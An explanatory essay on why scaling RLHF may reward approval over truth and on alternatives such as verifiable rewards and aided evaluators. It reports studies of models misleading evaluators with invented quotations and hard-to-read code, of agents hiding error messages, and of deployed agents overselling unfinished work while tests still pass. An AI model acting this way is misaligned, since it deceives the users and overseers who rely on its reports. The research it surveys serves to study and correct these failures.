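# Training AI for truth instead of approval, and helping human evaluators judge it: alternatives to scaling up reinforcement learning from human feedback

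## How training on human approval works, and why more of it may not help

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. Before RLHF, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which gives it a good deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions well. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model predicts people will choose.

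Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and people preferred the results to the summaries the posters had written. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to instructions of all kinds, producing models called InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but did not have this training.

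People do not always prefer the true answer. Whether collecting more ratings from more people would solve this problem depends on the kind of mistake the raters make. Following a rating through the training procedure shows why.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to a set of prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples and used the resulting model as the starting point for all later training. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A single ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

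People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training, so a reward model stands in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. What connects these numbers to the rankings is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−t), converts any number t to a value between 0 and 1. Answers with equal scores are each predicted to win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 is predicted to win about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 about 88%. The inverse, ln(P / (1 − P)), gives the gap in scores that fits an observed preference rate P. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, and the fit doesn't measure whether an answer is true.

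In the last step the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model learned its scores. They also tried weakening the penalty. With light optimisation, people liked the summaries better than before, but as optimisation increased, the reward model predicted more approval than people gave, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

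Some developers now leave out the reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, as a standard alternative for models whose weights are public. This method is easier to run, but the pairs still record people's choices, so any fault in those choices carries over to the model.

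### Three things that "reward" can mean

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards that are easy to confuse. The oracle reward is the score an answer would get if the scorer could plainly see whether it was correct. The human reward is the score evaluators give in practice, usually one person with limited time. The proxy reward is the automatic score used in training, such as the output of a reward model.

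In their programming task, a program earned the oracle reward if it passed every test in a suite of, on average, 34. Human evaluators had ten minutes per program and, in a pilot, wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so the proxy was whether the program passed the two simplest tests in the suite. The full suite provides a gold label, a trusted answer used to score both raters and models. Where no mechanical check exists, gold labels usually come from experts with ample time, so they are scarce.

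Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted to measure. It can exploit a gap between the preference model and the people whose judgments it imitates. This gap can be wide: in tests of stylistic biases, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. A person who looks at the output can at least notice this kind of failure and reject it. Reward hacking can also exploit a gap between people's judgments and the truth. Looking at the output doesn't help then, because the person doesn't see that the answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can widen this second gap by making wrong answers more convincing.

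### Random and systematic error

Raters' random and systematic errors have quite different effects on a model fitted to their ratings. Random errors, such as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button or misreads a sentence that the next rater reads correctly, have no consistent direction. Systematic errors skew ratings the same way each time, as when raters mistake fluency for knowledge.

As an invented example, suppose a model can give either a plain answer that is right or a polished answer that is wrong. Raters can tell which is right but slip 30% of the time, so they choose the right answer in 70% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap is then ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, in favour of the right answer. If raters slip 45% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.20. As long as they slip less than half the time, the gap still favours the right answer, and enough ratings will detect it.

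Now suppose that polish sways the raters, so that they prefer the wrong answer 65% of the time. The fitted gap is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, in favour of the wrong answer. The standard error is about 0.21 with a hundred ratings and about 0.02 with ten thousand, so more ratings make the estimate more precise, but it still favours the wrong answer. A small sample is more likely to favour the right answer by luck. The chance that a majority does so is about one in ten with ten ratings and practically zero with a hundred.

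Optimisation then enlarges the error. In the exact solution to the penalised objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model in the example gives each answer half the time and β is 0.2, the fully optimised model gives the wrong answer about 96% of the time, even though only 65% of raters preferred it.

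Experiments support the view that reward models can tolerate many random labeling errors. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), experimenters swapped randomly chosen labels in the training data. They had to swap about 16% of the labels for one reward model, and about 33% for a larger one, to halve the average margin between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels stayed competitive with one trained on clean data. In the label-swapping experiment, however, the reward models' scores followed answer length more closely as the noise grew, so random errors can also produce a bias.

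*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that a systematic bias among raters towards sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, passes into the fitted reward even with perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons, which remove sampling noise. The effect depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many mild ones. The researchers also tested publicly available reward models on questions that included a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

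Selecting the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made the model less sycophantic on most prompts, where the reward favoured the correction, but more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement. The effect also depends on the starting model. If it almost never agrees with the user's mistake, optimisation has little sycophancy to amplify. Approval training therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, but it doesn't correct raters' errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

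The rate at which raters agree with each other cannot reveal a mistake that they share. Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of about 73% among the contractors who produced their training data, which rules out a good deal of carelessness but not shared error. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this reasoning to stress and fatigue. If the effects on raters are independent and centred on a stable preference, they average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if no rater influences another. They offer this as a hypothesis about working conditions and have not yet measured it, but the statistical argument applies to any shared bias.

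### What scaling buys

"Scaling up RLHF" can mean several things, and not all of them reduce the same error. Collecting more ratings of the same kind reduces random error, but the returns are modest. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. More approval data can also do harm if the data are biased. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI said the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal (quoted in Futurism, *Flattening Flattery*).

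Larger reward models predict human choices more accurately. In the same summarisation experiments, doubling the model's size added about 1.8% in accuracy, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version came close to the accuracy of a single human. But accuracy here means agreement with human choices held back for testing, so a reward model that reproduced every mistake the raters share would score very well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, puts this more strongly in a passage that opens the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. He argues that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best predictor of their ratings is one that predicts the errors too. The two speakers in the dialogue disagree over how much follows from this. One asks why a reward that is slightly off in a known direction should be a disaster. The other answers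 that this would be fine if the reward were only slightly off everywhere, but that in some cases ratings are nowhere near what people want. The second speaker's point seems the important one for factual questions, because a developer can learn little from average accuracy over ordinary prompts about the prompts on which raters are reliably fooled.

Training raters or using experts can remove a systematic error. Stiennon and colleagues knew that labellers in an earlier project had given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought fairly poor. They gave their own labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. These labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expert labels and fact-checking among the remedies for a preference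 for fluent wrong answers. These methods work when someone already knows better than the raters and can teach or replace them.

More time per rating helps for a similar reason. Researchers usually approximate the oracle reward with experts who have no time limit. But extra time costs money, and some questions are too hard for experts even without a time limit. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments shows about the safety of a new model. They expect that careful selection of judges, better interfaces and structured deliberation would not be enough to fix this. They also think training makes the problem worse, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.

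So the case against scaling is narrow. More ratings from the same people under the same conditions cannot correct an error those people share, but better ratings can, within the limits of human judgement. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction for more elaborate schemes. A procedure can overcome noise with enough samples, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, it has to use different questions.

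### Where approval is the right signal, and what to do elsewhere

For many purposes, approval is the right thing to train on. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as with the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. If readers find an explanation clear, it is clear to them, and no hidden fact could prove them wrong. Questions of value are harder because people disagree and somebody has to decide whose ratings count, but the raters' views are still part of the evidence, and there is no answer key to check them against.

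Training on approval can also make a model more truthful when raters can see its mistakes. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of that improvement may come from training on example answers rather than on raters' comparisons. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect when raters can check answers against the source text.

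The problem is therefore limited to questions that have a correct answer which raters cannot reliably recognise. One response is to train on a truth-tracking objective, a reward that depends on whether an answer is correct rather than on whether a rater liked it. To compute this reward, a developer needs a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. The simplest verifiers run tests on code or compare a final number with an answer key, and rewards of this kind are now a standard part of training. The approach works only if the question has an answer that can be checked without excessive time or expense. The verifier must also be hard to fool, because a model in training will exploit a faulty verifier just as it exploits a faulty rater.

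The other response is to keep relying on human judgment but give evaluators help. UK AISI uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding AI systems correctly when people cannot efficiently judge what the systems do. One method is to give the evaluator an AI assistant that points out flaws or finds evidence. This assumes that judging with help is easier than judging alone, and that the evaluator can tell good help from bad, since an assistant that is persuasive but wrong adds a systematic error. A developer can tell whether the assistant has improved the verdicts or made them worse only by comparing them with gold labels, on questions that have them.

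## Measuring whether approval has come apart from correctness

A developer who trains a model on approval and sees approval rise has learned little about whether the model has become more truthful. To find out, the developer needs tasks with gold labels. People judge the model's answers from before and after training, working under the same limits as ordinary raters, and the developer compares their verdicts with the labels. Four figures are worth reporting:

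- correctness, the share of answers that match the gold label
- human approval, the share of answers that evaluators judge correct
- evaluator error, the share of verdicts that contradict the gold label in either direction
- the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right

Three of these are connected by a simple identity:

approval = correctness × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − correctness) × (false positive rate)

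Approval can rise because more answers are right, because evaluators recognise more of the right ones, or because they accept more of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers out of 100, and evaluators accept 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Approval is 60% and the false positive rate is 40%. After training, the model still gives 50 right answers and evaluators still accept 40 of them, but they now accept 30 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen to 70% and the false positive rate to 60%, although the model is no more accurate.

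For a fair comparison, evaluators should not know which version of the model wrote an answer, and nobody should judge the same question twice, because people get better at a question they have seen before. The false positive rate can rise even if no wrong answer has become more convincing, because training might correct the model's obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

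### The experiment of 2024

Their study, which took 150 hours of human evaluation, is the best-known use of this procedure. One of its two tasks was QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer. The model chose an option and argued for it, and an evaluator then had three minutes to decide, using the passage, the question and the argument. The other task was APPS, the set of programming problems from the previous section, for which evaluators had ten minutes per program.

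The researchers hired 35 evaluators for the reading task through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. The programming evaluators were 10 university students with Python experience. The researchers had started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts.

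Both models were small, at about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 was used for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned to imitate people's ratings of arguments about this kind of question, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. In programming, the two-test proxy from the previous section approximated human judgement quite well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators. The full test suite, which defined correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators' verdicts.

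| Task and training reward | Approval | Evaluator error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, but the evaluators on the reading task were close to guessing to begin with, because three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully.

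Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result alone. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, which had only ten evaluators (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for reading). Evaluators also tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

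The evaluators' written reasons show how the models misled them. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was often irrelevant, and some of the model's arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is harder to catch because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it.

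On programming tasks, wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, which the model had never seen, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so evaluators relied on testing instead. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The evaluator quickly found the mistake in the better program, where the faulty step had its own clearly separated function, but accepted the worse program.

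The researchers also tried to catch the errors without relying on people, using a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe did little better than guessing on the models from this study.

### The same models trained on correctness

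In an experiment reported in an appendix, the researchers replaced the approval-like reward with the oracle reward. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased far less than under the approval-like rewards. On programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. On reading questions, they chose "unsure" more often.

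The more accurate model won less approval because its reward depended only on the option it chose, so a careful argument and a rambling one received the same reward. The model also gave its answer before its argument, so a good argument could not help it choose the right option. Training therefore did nothing to keep the arguments clear or relevant. An evaluator with three minutes has little else to judge by, and the study counted "unsure" as a failure to approve. In programming, by contrast, the reward applied to the code itself, which the evaluator inspected and could run.

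In the invented example, suppose training on correctness raises the model's right answers from 50 to 60, but the explanations get worse and evaluators accept only 36 of the right answers and 14 of the 40 wrong ones. Approval falls from 60% to 50% while correctness rises by ten points. A developer who chose between the two trained models by approval would pick the one that misleads people. The accurate model also has a defect, because people who cannot tell that an answer is right cannot safely act on it. One response is to train models to give explanations that people can check, as the section on help for evaluators discusses.

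### A fault in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found a serious problem in its code. During training, the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward model received no story at all, so it could not check answers against the text. The model being trained usually lacked the text it needed to answer, so it could only guess and argue well. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

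They then repeated one of the three experiments, the reading task with general preferences, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer model that could take in longer texts, Llama 3.1, and they also changed the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%.

To separate the causes, they removed the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected. It did not fall as the reward rose, although it had in the original study and in their reproduction of it. So the missing stories explain why the original model failed to improve, but the decline in accuracy depended on the older model or the older prompts, and they did not find out which.

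Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reading experiment or the programming one, and they used no human evaluators. A model can become both more accurate and more convincing when it is wrong, so their accuracy figures don't show how the false positive rate would have changed. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how much it happens in standard training on paid annotators' ratings.

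Wen and colleagues responded that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators cannot check long articles either. That is true of many raters, but the paper had presented its training as standard practice and did not mention the shortened stories. The reading experiments now seem good evidence for what happens when a reward cannot depend on the truth, but poor evidence for how often ordinary RLHF uses such a reward. The programming result is stronger, because the paper disclosed that the weak reward was part of the design. Even so, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

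The same caution applies to the oracle experiment. If its models also read shortened stories, the reading model had little room to improve, and the programming half of the appendix is more informative.

Anyone repeating the measurement can guard against this with three checks. Before training, a person or a strong model should confirm that the inputs to both the model in training and the reward model contain enough information to answer the questions. Counting how often the model picks each option will reveal if it has stopped using the question to choose its answer. A copy trained on the oracle reward serves as a control. If its correctness does not rise, the model could not have learned the task, and its failure to improve under an approval reward is not evidence about approval.

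### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when a model sees everything but its evaluator sees only some of it, as when a user rates a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it drew on. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the work by its average value under that belief. This average replaces the score r in the Bradley-Terry formula of the previous section. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns how good each course of events looks to the evaluator and trains the model to maximise that.

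For any course of events, let G be its true value and G_obs its apparent value. Two errors are possible:

overestimate = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimate = max(0, G − G_obs)

The paper defines two failures by comparing the model's behaviour with the behaviour that is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the model's behaviour looks better than the best behaviour does, and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the model's behaviour by less on average, but its true value is lower because the model has given up something of value to make a good impression. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. According to the main theorem, if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, then a model trained to look as good as possible to the evaluator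 must show at least one of these failures.

In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install a driver and then a software package, and the evaluator sees only a log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, which is worth 1. It can try to install the package with normal logging, which is worth 11 if the installation works and −4 if it fails. Or it can try with error messages switched off, which is worth 11 if that works and −5 if it fails, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures. If the log ends after the driver, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install the package, failed, and hid the failure.

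Suppose the installation works half the time and the evaluator thinks the two explanations of a silent log are equally likely. The evaluator then scores a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

- Normal logging is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, and looks like 3.5.
- Hiding errors is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0, but looks like (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5.

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation.

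A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this, but only if the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Above that threshold, silence looks worse than an admitted failure, so the agent no longer gains by hiding one. But suspicion can also cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop, which is worth 1, but stopping leaves a silent log, which looks to the evaluator as if it is worth −4.4. Trying with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator sees it that way. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification.

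In simulations with these numbers, standard RLHF learned exactly these two behaviours. Lang and colleagues then gave the training procedure a correct model of what the evaluator believed. It learned the best behaviour in three of four test cases, though they put one of these successes down to luck. It failed in the fourth, where the agent hides errors half the time. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the procedure cannot learn from any number of ratings that the evaluator minds errors being hidden. The method also requires someone to know what evaluators believe, which will vary from person to person.

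The theorem describes the end point of training with unlimited data and doesn't estimate how large the effect is in practice. It also doesn't quite fit the reading experiment, where evaluators had the whole passage and lacked only time, although text that evaluators have no time to read is in effect hidden from them. The result extends to direct preference optimisation.

### Reports on current models

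AI agents now do long stretches of work that users see only in summary. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks and where a program could not easily check the result. His impression is that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it, especially where checking is hard.

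In one of his cases, which is close to the installation example, an agent was setting up new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. In another case, he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure some code. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested was unchanged. In its summary, the model said it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said no.

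A second AI acting as reviewer helped, but the first model's write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewer as well. Greenblatt guesses that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, where a model may have scored well by leaving out a difficult part and not mentioning it. This explanation isn't specific to human approval, since the graders could have been people, other models or incomplete tests.

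His account describes his experience and includes no gold labels or comparison from before and after training, so none of the four figures can be calculated from it. He says that his use is unusual, because his tasks are very hard and his agents run for a long time on their own, and that this probably makes the problems more frequent. Newer models have since come out. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for the models he used. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

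An AI laboratory employee who commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* largely accepted its description of the behaviour but objected to the overall picture. The commenter had known of the behaviour but had thought it rarer, and had probably underestimated its importance. In the commenter's view, current models have learned habits of misrepresenting their work, but they do not plan to deceive, scheme against their overseers or pursue harmful goals of their own, and they usually admit mistakes when asked. The commenter considered this problem easier to detect and measure than the ones many researchers had feared, and concluded that the field puts too much effort into research on scheming compared with scalable oversight.

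Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He was less sure that models never take deliberate steps to cover up mistakes, and he had not expected much scheming from models of this ability. He also admitted that he had wrongly predicted that companies would easily train such behaviour away before release.

The two sides mostly agree that the behaviour occurs but disagree about how worrying it is. If a model describes its failures when asked but otherwise omits them, an evaluator who always asks will have a lower false positive rate than one who reads only the summary. Adding a condition in which evaluators always ask would take little extra work in a study.

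### The case for better approval data

These studies don't prove that a developer has to give up training on approval. The human evaluators had only minutes to judge, and the simulated evaluator had an incomplete log. Experts with more time, giving more detailed feedback, might provide a reward that matches the truth closely enough to train on.

The theory gives this idea some support. If evaluators see everything that matters, apparent and true value are equal. They are also equal on average if an evaluator knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly from that. This second condition is unrealistic, but it suggests that raters should at least know how a model usually fails. Fully informed ratings are expensive, and Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of mixing a few of them with many cheaper ones.

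The corrected reading experiment supports the same conclusion. Its reward model was still based on people's general preferences, but training with it raised accuracy by 23 points once its input included the story. Some of that gain may come from the newer model and the new prompts, but accuracy barely changed when they were used without the story.

The original study is less encouraging, though it tests the idea only in part. Its evaluators were trained and screened and had a financial incentive to be right, but the trained models still misled them more often. In one of the two reading experiments, the task-specific reward model learned from the ratings of people who had no time limit, yet evaluator error rose more than in the other. But careful ratings help only if the reward model receives the information the raters used. These raters were not given the full text of the story either, and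 according to Chandna and colleagues, they relied on aids such as debates and a tool that verified quotations, while the reward model had neither the story nor the aids.

More time would probably have helped the programmers, who used over nine of their ten minutes on average. It would have helped less if they had spent it writing more of the simple tests that the trained model's programs already passed. Practice and majority votes can also improve ratings, as the section on dividing the work between people and AI raters describes. Finer-grained feedback, in which raters mark individual claims or steps, might expose an invented quotation that they would miss when giving an overall verdict, but only if they look it up.

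Wen and colleagues say they did not test finer-grained feedback or evaluators of different ability. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on quick ratings and another on slow, expert ratings, giving both reward models the full inputs. A new group of time-limited evaluators would then judge the results, and their judgments would be compared with gold labels.

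## Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human rater with a program that checks answers. Developers train the model on questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems and coding tasks, and reward it whenever the program accepts an answer. A polished but wrong answer gets no reward, provided the program recognises that it is wrong.

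### One update, worked through

Training repeats four steps. The developer picks a batch of questions. The model attempts each question several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. The checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that attempts scoring above the average for their question become more likely and the others less likely.

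A widely used algorithm for the last step is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It turns each attempt's reward, r, into an advantage, A:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The sign of the advantage decides whether the attempt becomes more or less probable, and its size decides how hard the update pushes.

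Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so if the model makes a mistake but recovers and gets the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake too.

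If the checker also wrongly passes a third attempt, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.48, and all three passing attempts get +1.29. The update then reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as each of the two right ones, and it reinforces the right ones about a quarter less than before.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. If only one of the eight passes, it gets +2.65, so a rare pass has a large effect.

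GRPO also limits how much the model gains from changing an attempt's probability in a single update, and it usually includes the KL penalty described earlier. These limits slow the model's movement towards whatever the checker accepts, but they do not correct the checker's mistakes. GRPO differs from the older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT mainly in where the baseline comes from. The older algorithm trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the score, while GRPO uses the group's average score.

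### From DeepSeek-R1 to current training

The practice of scoring solutions as right or wrong against a reference answer dates back to 2022, according to *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's o1 model drew wide attention to reasoning models in 2024, and DeepSeek then published a full method for training them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

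Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a model trained only to predict text and saw no example solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. A program checked maths by comparing the final answer with the key, and checked code by running it against prepared tests. The model also received a separate formatting reward for keeping its reasoning apart from its answer. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also learned, without examples, to check its work and try other approaches more often, which made its answers longer.

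DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without learned reward models because it had seen models hack them in long runs. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, the company added example conversations and a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another language model. It used this preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

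In April 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) still described training on verifiable tasks as the newest of three methods, alongside training on example answers and on preference data. Training on verifiable tasks has since grown a great deal. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a run with 1,568 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, about fifty times as many attempts per step as R1-Zero. The run cost $2.6 million. Its tasks covered coding, general office work, visual work and cybersecurity, and the model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi also used an AI grader to compare attempts at the same question, because a pass-or-fail test gives a clumsy solution the same score as a good one.

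The best split of computing power between this training and ordinary text prediction seems to depend on model size. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% to 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million parameters.

### What a pass establishes

When a model's output passes a check, a developer can conclude the least if the check only matches the final answer, usually more if it runs a set of tests, and the most if it verifies a formal proof.

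Matching an answer key shows only that a model's final answer is the expected one. A model that guesses on four-option questions will pass a quarter of the time, and even where guessing is harder, right answers can rest on wrong reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that models solved less than 5% of the time. An RLVR-trained model had solved six such problems from AIME 2024, and for two of them none of its right answers came with correct reasoning. On a set of easier school problems, this happened for 2 of 25. Luck should matter most on problems that models rarely solve, so the rate is probably lower on other problems.

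The reasoning can also fail to clearly support the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which a second model tried to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding final answers is not enough to make reasoning checkable. The reading model trained on the oracle reward in the previous section had the same defect.

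An answer key also has to be right, up to date and easy to compare with what the model writes. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a reward computed from an old copy of the web will reinforce outdated facts. Su and colleagues found that a simple rule could fairly easily verify only 60.3% of the reference answers in a collection of real maths exam questions, and 45.4% in a collection covering many subjects. The rest need a checker, usually another model, that can recognise the same answer in different words.

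Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Guessing rarely passes a good set of tests, and they check the work itself instead of a single line at the end. But they don't cover inputs that nobody thought to include. They also miss side effects, such as a program returning the right number but deleting a file, unless someone has written a test for them. And they can pass when the work doesn't achieve its purpose, as in Greenblatt's restructuring job, where the tests passed because the program was still using the old code.

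A formal proof covers every input a theorem applies to, including those a set of tests would miss. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel is sound and the proof uses only accepted axioms, the theorem as written is true.

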